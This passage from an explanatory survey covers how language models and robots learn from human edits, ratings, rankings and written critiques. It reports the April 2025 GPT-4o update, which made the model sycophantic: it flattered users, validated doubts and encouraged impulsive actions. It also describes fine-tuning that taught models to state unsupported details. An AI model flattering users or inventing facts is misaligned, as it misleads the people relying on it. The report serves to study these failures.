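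The descriptions were often imprecise. In the version whose summaries needed the least editing, 48% of descriptions were closer to the true preference than to the preferences for other kinds of document, compared with 20% by chance. Seven evaluators, by majority vote, still preferred its summary to the best competing method's in 11 of 15 pairs. In another small test, people who edited summaries to fit an assigned preference left 60% of the system's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% when the model was given the true preference.

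An edit can also teach a model to revise, with the draft as input and the edited version as the target. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (2025) collects written feedback and edits from human annotators for *inference-time scaling*, which means using more computation on an answer while the model is in use. It focuses on open-ended, general tasks, where an automatic check usually can't determine whether one draft is better than another. Annotators edit as a job, whereas the staff member in our example edits because the email has to go to a customer. That gives the staff member a reason to get it right, but also to stop as soon as it is good enough.

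### Facts that only the editor knows

Suppose the staff member phones the warehouse and adds "Your parcel left Rotterdam this morning" to the draft. The email is now better, but the assistant's input contained nothing about Rotterdam. Supervised fine-tuning on many such edits would teach the assistant to write specific, plausible details whether or not it has evidence for them.

Edits like this are common in medicine. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from a product that drafts notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited had at least one edit the model's inputs didn't support. A clinician might have added a recent test result or something a colleague had said. The addition may well be true, but the model couldn't have inferred it from its inputs.

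They also distinguished changes to medical content from changes to style, and generally useful changes from personal preferences, such as bullet points over paragraphs. A single edited note can mix all of these, so a language model first splits the changes into *atomic edits*, each with one intention.

The real notes aren't public, so Jeong and colleagues built a semi-synthetic dataset from 5,821 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a public collection of patient records. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters drafted summaries of each patient's stay from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written, first in content and then in style. Nurse practitioners reviewed a random sample of 25 edits and judged all of them to be changes a practitioner could reasonably make.

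Fine-tuning on the edited summaries made the models' drafts more like the clinicians' summaries but less faithful to the patients' notes:

| Model | Match with clinicians' medical terms, before and after | Accuracy against the notes, from 1 to 5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4 billion parameters | 0.23 → 0.36 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.25 → 0.38 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.29 → 0.36 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

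A developer who checked only the match with clinicians' summaries would have concluded that the training worked.

Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 label each atomic edit and undo those the notes didn't support before training. If a clinician corrected a dose to match the notes and also added a conversation the notes didn't mention, the model trained only on the corrected dose. This kept much of the improvement in matching the clinicians' summaries, with little or no loss of accuracy. The drafts were also longer after training, which left more room for errors. The 7-billion-parameter model's drafts grew from an average of 109 words to 220.

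Nurse practitioners compared drafts for ten admissions. In 80% of cases, they judged the untrained model's draft better supported than the draft from the model trained on raw edits. When the model was trained on filtered edits instead, they judged its draft at least as well supported as the untrained model's in 90% of cases. The sample is small, but automatic measures on more cases showed the same pattern.

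Undoing personal edits as well gave the best-supported drafts for two of the models but reduced their gains in matching the clinicians' summaries, so some edits labelled as personal probably contained useful information. The labels were also unreliable. GPT-5.5 agreed with experts on whether an edit was personal in only 52% of cases, and the experts were unanimous on 64%. Agreement on whether an edit was supported was higher, at 78% for the 4-billion-parameter model's drafts. Some edits labelled unsupported may have had support in notes missing from MIMIC-III.

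The study tested only fine-tuning on edited texts, but the other signals have similar problems. In a preference pair, the email that mentions Rotterdam ranks above the one that doesn't, so training still favours unsupported detail. Edit distance can reward guessing. If the assistant invents a delivery date, the staff member may only need to change one word, but if it says the date is unknown, they have to write a new sentence. The invented date therefore results in a smaller edit distance, even though it could do harm if the staff member doesn't notice it.

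### What the robot has that the language model lacks

The one-feature rule picks from a short list of physical features supplied by the robot's designer, but there is no complete list of what makes a good email. Atomic edits are the nearest equivalent, because a developer can keep one intended change and undo another. Even so, a single intended change can have several effects. Deleting an apology also shortens the email, so that edit alone can't show whether the staff member wanted fewer apologies or fewer words.

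It is also easier to extend a push to the rest of a path than to extend an edit to the rest of a text. If someone wants the arm further from the laptop at one moment, they almost certainly want it further away a fraction of a second later. An edit to one word doesn't imply a similar edit to the next. A staff member who changes "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in the first line of an email may overlook "in two days" in the last line, and a model trained to copy the edited version then learns from an email that contradicts itself.

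People who push robots can also have reasons that the robot's reward leaves out, such as keeping a noisy arm away from a sleeping colleague. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, observe that such a push looks irrelevant because it isn't the best way to achieve any of the objectives the robot is considering. Their robot learns less from pushes that its objectives explain poorly, and in a user study this reduced unintended learning.

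Filtering out unsupported edits applies similar caution to text. But the robot learns only weights from a push, so if it misreads one, it ends up with the wrong priorities. A language model that copies an edit can also learn to state things that aren't true. Sometimes it is better to give the model the missing information. If the company connected its assistant to the warehouse's records, the assistant could write the sentence about Rotterdam itself, and the staff member's edit would become a good example to learn from.

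## What happened to ratings and rankings?

Someone without the writing skill to edit an email can still give it two stars, or sort five drafts from best to worst, because that only takes an opinion about which emails are good. In early work on live ratings, people trained software agents and small robots by pressing buttons as they watched. Language model developers get ratings from paid annotators and from the thumbs-up buttons in their products. They also collect rankings, but usually break them into pairs before training.

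### Predicting the trainer

Suppose a person watches a robot arm carry a mug near a laptop, pressing one key for "good" and another for "bad". Reinforcement learning can treat each press as a reward and maximise the total, but an arm praised for moving away from the laptop can then earn more praise by drifting back and moving away again. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) cites earlier research in which learners fell into cycles like this.

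Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, proposed treating a press as a label on what the learner has just done. In their method, TAMER, the learner trains a model Ĥ to predict the person's feedback on each action a in each state s, then takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s, a')$$

TAMER doesn't add up future feedback, because an attentive trainer's feedback already takes the consequences into account. If the arm turns towards the laptop, the person can press "bad" before it gets there. When nobody presses anything, the model stays the same, since the person may have stopped paying attention. The learner also needs no special method for trying new actions, because each "bad" lowers the predicted feedback for that action until another action has the highest prediction, which the learner tries next.

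People react late, so a press may be about something the arm did a second ago. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, weight the error on each recent action by the probability w that the person meant that action:

$$\ell = w\left[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\right]^2$$

Here h is the feedback. They assume that a press comes between 0.2 and 4 seconds after the behaviour it refers to, with every delay in that range equally likely. An action that filled one second of that range gets a weight of 1/3.8, or about 0.26, and one that ended five seconds before the press gets a weight of zero.

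Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris players. After two practice runs, their learners were clearing an average of 66 lines per game by the third. The automatic methods in the comparison had learned little or nothing by then, though the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Warnell and colleagues trained a deep network to play the Atari game Bowling with 15 minutes of feedback, and it often outscored the people who had trained it.

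### Ratings that depend on the learner

TAMER assumes that an action in a given situation deserves the same feedback whenever it happens. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing green squares. They had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two attempts, some people saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, some saw it take a safe but slow detour, and some saw it take the best route. In the third attempt, everyone saw it take the detour and rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

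Whether people praised or punished the same step depended on what the dog had done before. People whose dog had previously walked through the green gave the step 9.8 on average, while those who had seen the detour gave it −18.3 and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback like this is close to the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the policy π would usually do:

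$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage of an action a is Q − V, where Q is the expected return from taking a and then following the policy, and V is the expected return from following the policy throughout. For example, the wide, near and direct paths for the mug are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a teacher who cares about the laptop. If the arm nearly always takes the direct path over the keyboard, the near path has an advantage of about 1, and the teacher praises it. Once the arm has learned to take the wide path, the near path has an advantage of about −1, and the teacher says "bad".

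Their algorithm, COACH, uses the feedback f as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy directly, without a model of the trainer:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

θ stands for the policy's parameters and α is the step size. With f at 1, this is the same update as behavioural cloning, with the robot's own action as the demonstration. With f at −1, it makes the action less likely.

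COACH taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still, and later rewarded it just once for doing so. The single reward was lower than TAMER had predicted, so the prediction for staying still fell and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to stay still. But the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so the comparison doesn't show how either method would do with ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learning from raw images in Minecraft.

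The ratings in the dog experiment only partly fit the advantage. A dog that always takes the detour has an advantage of about zero for taking it again, yet people gave that dog a clearly negative score. They may have been punishing it for failing to improve, or comparing it with the best route. Kaufmann and colleagues say TAMER treats feedback as the value of an action if everything afterwards goes as well as possible. People's ratings may mix that value with the advantage.

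The evidence that ratings drift over time is weaker. MacGlashan and colleagues cite studies in which people gave less feedback as training went on, but either fatigue or rising standards could explain that. In the Tetris experiment, most people stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think the learner could get any better. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as the learner improves, but hadn't tested it.

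Like TAMER's Ĥ, a language model's reward model predicts a score for the output itself. This may cause little trouble with paid annotators, who usually judge a fixed set of answers without watching the model improve. Users of a chat assistant are more like the dog trainers. If they have come to expect better answers, they may give a thumbs-down to an email that would have earned a thumbs-up two years earlier, and a reward model trained on both years' data would get opposite labels for the same text.

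### Turning a ranking into pairs

In a ranking, the person only has to put attempts in order, so there is no scale to drift. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to rankings by treating each one as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all K attempts, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp(r_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp(r_j)}$$

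Here r_k is the reward of the attempt in place k. If three drafts of the email have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the person picks the best one first with probability e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.67. They then pick the better of the other two with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or 0.73. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the two, or 0.49.

A simpler method splits the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each, as if someone had judged the pairs separately. Three separate comparisons of these drafts would form a cycle about 13% of the time, for example with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, but a ranking can't contain a cycle. The pairs also contain less information than the same number of separate judgments could. Nine answers give 36 pairs, but 19 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one of the 362,880 possible orders.

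In robot and game learning, the best-known use of rankings is T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). It learns a reward from mediocre demonstrations that someone has ranked. Suppose three clumsy demonstrations move the mug past the laptop at distances of 2, 5 and 10 centimetres, and the teacher ranks the wider passes higher. Copying the best one would keep the mug 10 centimetres away. A reward learned from the ranking may keep rising with distance, so a policy trained on it could keep the mug further away than anyone demonstrated. It could also keep the mug too far away, because the ranking doesn't indicate how much distance is enough.

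T-REX takes short clips from two demonstrations and trains the reward model with the pairwise formula to give a higher total reward to the clip from the better demonstration. On simulated robots and Atari games, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. A person doesn't always have to rank the demonstrations, because attempts recorded while a learner improves are already roughly in order from worst to best.

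InstructGPT's developers also split their annotators' rankings into pairs. The loss for the reward model r averaged over all the pairs in a ranking:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{y_i \succ y_j} \log \sigma\left(r(x, y_i) - r(x, y_j)\right)$$

The developers trained the reward model on all the pairs from one prompt together. When they shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the model overfitted because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs. Keeping the pairs together also took less computation, since the model had to process each answer only once.

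Language model post-training therefore adopted ranking mainly as an efficient way to collect comparisons. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* reports that few public datasets keep the full rankings. The survey lists methods from 2023 to 2025 that train on whole lists, including some based on ListMLE, which maximises the Plackett-Luce probability. According to the survey, these methods should need fewer samples and give more consistent orderings. But ranking gets harder for people as the list grows, so annotators may mark only the best and worst few answers, or sort the answers into tiers.

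### The same answers, rated and compared

Ratings of language model answers often cover several attributes. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) collected such ratings for about 37,000 samples because comparisons don't specify what makes one answer more helpful, and models trained on them can favor long answers just for their length. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), defines each score in words. For helpfulness, a 4 means the answer fully matches the spirit of the request, a 2 means it is partly helpful but misses the overall goal, and a 0 means it is useless. Annotators also scored correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

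Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used the same prompts and answers to test ratings against comparisons. After rating both answers, annotators chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers then trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label. For ratings, the model learned to predict the score by minimising its squared error. For comparisons, the most successful loss multiplied the usual one by the strength m of the preference, from 1 to 3:

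$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\left(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\right)$$

Here y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. A pair marked "much better" counts as much as three marked "slightly better". They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model has to score the better of two answers higher:

| Training data | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4% |
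| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

Ratings did as well as comparisons on a benchmark that itself consists of comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. Ignoring how strongly annotators preferred one response over another, as the early work at Anthropic did, lowered the score by 1.2 points. Combining ratings and comparisons gave the best result, but the differences were small, and all the models scored above 90%.

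The extra attributes didn't improve the overall score, but they can be used to steer a model towards different preferences. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) tests this with HelpSteer2, which has 10,679 prompts with two rated answers each. It uses the five attributes to define different targets and measures how well a model can be steered towards each. One person may want a brief email and another a detailed one, and separate scores for verbosity and helpfulness can serve both. A pairwise comparison records only one choice, in which the annotator has already combined the attributes.

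### Are comparisons easier and more reliable?

People who prefer comparisons often argue that raters use scales differently. If one rater gives every email one more star than another does, their ratings conflict even when they agree about which emails are better. In a comparison, the extra star cancels out, because the same person judges both emails. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* adds that raters tend to avoid the ends of a scale and that the order in which they see the answers affects their scores.

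Asking annotators how much better one answer is brings back some of this problem. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The raw preferences scored 0.489. The score rose to 0.843 when they kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed by more than two steps. Dropping pairs whose average was near zero raised it to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings. But that last step alone removed 22% of the pairs in the sample, including many on which annotators disagreed about the winner, so the higher figure is poor evidence that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Annotators had also rated both answers just before comparing them, which may have made their choices more careful.

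It also isn't clear that comparisons are easier than ratings. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which presents a platform for collecting feedback on games and simulated robots, reports that crowdsourcing tends to favour comparisons but that ratings can be less demanding. If the scale has only "good", "average" and "bad", a person can watch one clip and judge it, while comparing requires watching two clips and remembering the first. Choosing between two very similar emails can also take longer than noticing that both are fine.

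Comparisons pick up finer differences than ratings. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record a small improvement. Overall, though, the two kinds of label largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the gap in helpfulness scores.

Ratings also show how good an answer is, which comparisons don't. Two bad emails can each get a 1, but in a comparison one of them has to win. Wang and colleagues had to add an option for pairs in which neither answer was any good. Their rating models also gave scores that mostly stayed between 0 and 4 and could be interpreted on their own, so a developer could keep every training example that scored above 3. The best comparison model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which made sense only next to the scores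 of other answers to the same prompt. Ratings can therefore help rank answers to different prompts, which ordinary preference data doesn't do, if annotators apply the scale the same way to every prompt.

### Learning from one answer at a time

A comparison needs two attempts at the same task. In a product, the assistant usually writes one email, and a robot in someone's kitchen carries the mug once. A user can still press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (2024) introduced a way to train a language model on such labels without pairs. Like direct preference optimisation, it looks at how much more probable an answer is under the policy than under the reference model, the one that training started from. If r is the natural logarithm of that ratio, the loss for each label is:

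$$\ell = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\right] & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

The baseline z₀ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model on average, β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for good and bad answers. Suppose z₀ is 0 and the other three are 1. If the policy is as likely to write an email as the reference model, the loss is 0.5 whether the email is labeled good or bad. If the policy becomes twice as likely to write it, the loss falls to 0.33 for a good email and rises to 0.67 for a bad one.

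KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO's baseline, like COACH's, depends on the current policy. In COACH, the person judges behavior relative to that policy, while KTO takes a plain "good" or "bad" label and calculates the baseline itself.

Learning from single labels matters most when the labels are unbalanced. If users give 900 thumbs-down and 100 thumbs-up, a developer can raise λ_D so that the bad examples don't outweigh the good ones. *SLIME* (2026) describes KTO as able to handle such extreme imbalances and to match or beat direct preference optimisation. The original KTO paper found the same in its experiments, but cautioned that no loss is best in every setting.

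One reason is that KTO's loss flattens at both ends, so its updates are largest when r is near the baseline and shrink as r moves away in either direction. If the policy assigns a very low probability to an email and a user gives it a thumbs-up, the policy changes little. That is useful if the user pressed the wrong button, but not if the email was good in a way that the policy hadn't yet learned. Direct preference optimisation, by contrast, makes its largest updates on the pairs that the policy gets most wrong.

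Researchers have since applied the method to other kinds of models. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses it on models that refine a whole passage over several steps instead of generating one token at a time. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

### Rating single steps

A thumbs-down on a long solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label each step of a maths solution as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which scores steps, and compared it with a model trained only on whether final answers were correct. Each model was used to choose the best of many attempts at each problem. The process reward model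 chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers.

Labeling each step of a written solution is close to what TAMER's trainers did, but text makes it easier. A person rating a moving arm has a fraction of a second to react, and the learning algorithm has to estimate which movement the rating refers to. A written solution stays on the page, so the annotator can mark a specific step. Labeling by hand is still slow, so *Math-Shepherd* (2024) has a model produce the labels. The model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the step gets a good label if those attempts reach the correct answer. The labels therefore depend on the model's ability to finish the solution, and a correct but unusual step can get a bad label because the model fails to continue from it.

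By August 2026, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* was extending the same idea to agents, where a label can apply to a single tool call or an intermediate goal. Software can often check these steps. If the assistant looks up an order before writing the email, a script can confirm that it used the right order number. A person or a model still has to judge whether the email sounds sincere.

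### When thumbs became part of the reward

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

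OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. One update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A small example shows how weights can have this effect. A staff member asks whether an email is ready to send. One answer points out that the delivery date is hard to find, and it scores 2 on the primary signal and 0 on the thumbs signal. Another answer calls the email perfect and scores 1 on each. The honest answer wins 2 to 1.5 if the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary signal, but the flattering answer wins 3 to 2 if it has twice the weight.

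Besides using the thumbs data, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have contributed to the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user can rate advice as soon as they read it but may not learn for weeks whether it was good.

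Before the update's release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI was concerned enough to change the model's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

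Replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with comparisons might not have helped, because people can prefer a flattering answer to an honest one as easily as they can give the flattering one a thumbs-up. OpenAI's user trials track both ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal, and a model that had learned to please users would tend to pass them. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good.

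## What do written critiques add to a score?

Suppose a reviewer gives the late-order email two stars. Training on that score can make the model less likely to write that email, but the stars don't show whether the problem was the date, the apology or the offer of a refund. A critique can show where the error is, which rule it broke and one way to fix it: "The third sentence promises a refund. Refunds need a manager's approval, so offer to ask for one instead."

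A five-star rating carries at most 2.3 bits of information because it has only five possible values. A written critique chosen from just ten possible sentences can carry 3.3 bits. But reinforcement learning maximises a numerical reward, so researchers need a way to turn the critique into a change in behaviour.

Developers use critiques in four ways. A critique can guide a rewrite, which then becomes a training target. A model can learn to take critiques as input and respond to them well. Software can convert a critique into rewards for particular tokens or passages. A person judging outputs can read a model's critique before giving an ordinary score.

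### Comments that guide a rewrite

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to read a model's summary of a Reddit post and describe its most important shortcoming in their own words. The model wrote five revised summaries for each comment, then judged which followed the comment best. The researchers then fine-tuned a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

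After training on 5,000 revisions, the model wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. The figure was 28.9% for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries and 22.5% for the model that wrote the original drafts. The gap between the two fine-tuned models is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Comparisons still worked better than comments in this experiment. The same annotators had chosen between pairs of summaries, and a reward model was trained on those choices. Using it to pick the best of 64 drafts beat every fine-tuned model, although this took far more computation per summary. Using it to choose among 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions raised the win rate to 50.8%, so the comments and comparisons seem to have provided partly different information.

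Much of the improvement came from having a second try. When the model revised a summary without the annotator's comment, people preferred the revision to the draft 59.4% of the time. With the comment, this rose to 63.9%, and choosing the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. The comments had a clearer effect on what the model fixed. Revisions addressed the annotator's main complaint 49.6% of the time with the comment and 30.8% without it.

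Only the largest model showed much ability to use written comments. Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of different sizes to delete certain offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else. The 175-billion-parameter model did this correctly 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2%, and the 1-billion-parameter model 1.7%.

The type of comment also seems to matter. In a smaller study the year before, the researchers wrote the comments themselves, often describing what the summary should include, and 100 comments were enough to beat the model that wrote the drafts. In the later study, 100 comments from a more varied group of annotators gave worse results than that model. A comment such as "Mention that she has already apologised" is nearly an edit, so it leaves the model less to infer than "this misses the point" does.

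### Critiques for the person who gives the score

OpenAI developed critique models to help people judge outputs that are hard to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned language models on human-written critiques of summaries. The models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the results suggested that even these models could recognize flaws that their critiques left out.

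In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train a model to critique code. To create examples with known errors, contractors first inserted bugs into model-written code and described each bug as if they had just found it. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the trained model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

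Here the training signal for the assistant is still a score or comparison, and the critique only improves the judgement behind it. A person can ignore a bad critique if they notice it is bad.

### Why a better second attempt doesn't improve the first

When the model itself sees the critique, the obvious way to train it is to let it answer, show it the critique, let it try again, and reward both attempts. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this usually improves the second attempt but does little for the first.

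The two attempts answer different prompts. The first prompt, x₀, is the customer's complaint, and the second, x₁, also contains the first draft and the critique. Rewarding a good second draft teaches the assistant to move the date closer to the top of the reply when a critic says it appears too late, but not to put it at the top of the first draft. A customer-service team would rather have a good first draft.

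The remedy is to train the model to produce the revised answer y₁ from the original prompt. Song and colleagues call this self-distillation, because the model that has read the critique acts as the teacher of the same model without it. The update is:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_1)}\left[\left(R(y_1) - b_0\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)\right]$$

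R is the reward for the revised answer, and the baseline b₀ is the average reward of the model's first attempts at the same problem. Training makes the model more likely to give a revision as its first answer if the revision scores above this average, and less likely if it scores below.

Most reinforcement learning of this sort would use the average reward of the revisions as the baseline. The usual method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. But if the critiques are so helpful that all eight revisions are correct, every reward equals the average of 1 and the model learns nothing. This happens to about two thirds of groups when each revision has a 95% chance of being correct. If the baseline is instead the average reward of the first attempts, b₀, and two of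 the eight first attempts were correct, then b₀ is 0.25 and every correct revision has an advantage of 0.75. That advantage falls to zero only when the first attempts are all correct too.

The update also leaves out a correction that is standard in theory. The model writes the revisions after reading the critique, so an unbiased estimate would weight each revision by π(y₁ | x₀)/π(y₁ | x₁), the ratio of its probabilities without and with the critique. This ratio is a product over all the tokens. For a 100-token revision, it is about 0.006 if each token is 5% less likely without the critique, and about 130 if each is 5% more likely. A few revisions would then dominate the training. Song and colleagues found that leaving the correction out worked better than including it with limits on its size, even though this biases the estimate.

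### Learning to predict the critique

Their other method asks the model to predict what the critic will write about its answer y. It adds the following loss to the usual reinforcement learning on both attempts, where c is the critique:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

One reason predicting critiques can improve a model's answers is that rewards are rare when the model is bad at a task. The starting model in this experiment solved one puzzle in about one of every thousand attempts, so a thousand attempts would produce roughly one success to learn from. They would also produce about a thousand critiques, each with many tokens to predict. Song and colleagues argue, under simplified assumptions, that predicting critiques changes parts of the model's internal representation that rare successes barely affect.

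After training, the model can also write an answer, predict the criticism, and revise. On logic puzzles and maths, the gains from repeating these steps levelled off after a few rounds.

In the main experiment, the learner was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the critic was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion. The table gives scores for first attempts, made without a critique. Each maths model trained on one of two problem sets, named in brackets.

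| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (grid puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
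| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench stories, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Two-attempt training was about as good as one-attempt training on most tasks, as expected from the argument about different prompts. Binary Matrix was a large exception. There, ordinary training with critiques raised first-attempt performance from almost zero to 95%, so improvement on the second attempt can sometimes carry over to the first.

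The new methods helped most on puzzles and stories, where the test problems closely resembled the training ones. On competition maths, the gains were a few points. Some of the puzzle gains came from getting the model to stop repeating the same wrong answer. In one example, it had started answering that every problem was impossible. A reward of zero does little to explain that mistake, but a critique can contradict it directly.

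Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both tasks they tested, logic puzzles and maths, so the content of the critiques mattered as well as the chance to try again.

### Models that respond to comments

A chat assistant also needs to respond well when a user complains. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) train models to do this in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*. A student model tries to solve a problem in conversation with a teacher model that has private information, such as the correct answer. The student earns a reward if it reaches a solution before the conversation ends. The teacher can be a frozen copy of the student, so its only advantage may be the private information.

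Student models trained on maths conversations also made better use of comments on code, and those trained on code conversations made better use of comments on maths. They became more likely to ask for missing information instead of guessing, although every training problem was complete from the start. They asked questions much more often when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on conversations with useful questions inserted. An assistant with this skill might ask which warehouse holds an order before promising a delivery date. Unlike self-distillation, this training requires someone to answer.

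### Turning words into credit for particular tokens

Several methods convert a critique into separate rewards for tokens or passages. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, Text2Grad, which matches phrases in the critique to the passages they describe and gives each passage its own reward. The rewards preserve the location of an error but lose much of the reason for it. For example, a penalty on "we will refund you" doesn't include the rule about a manager's approval.

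Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, get credit for each token without a separate reward model. The model writes an answer, receives feedback f, and then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the same answer if it had known the feedback:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

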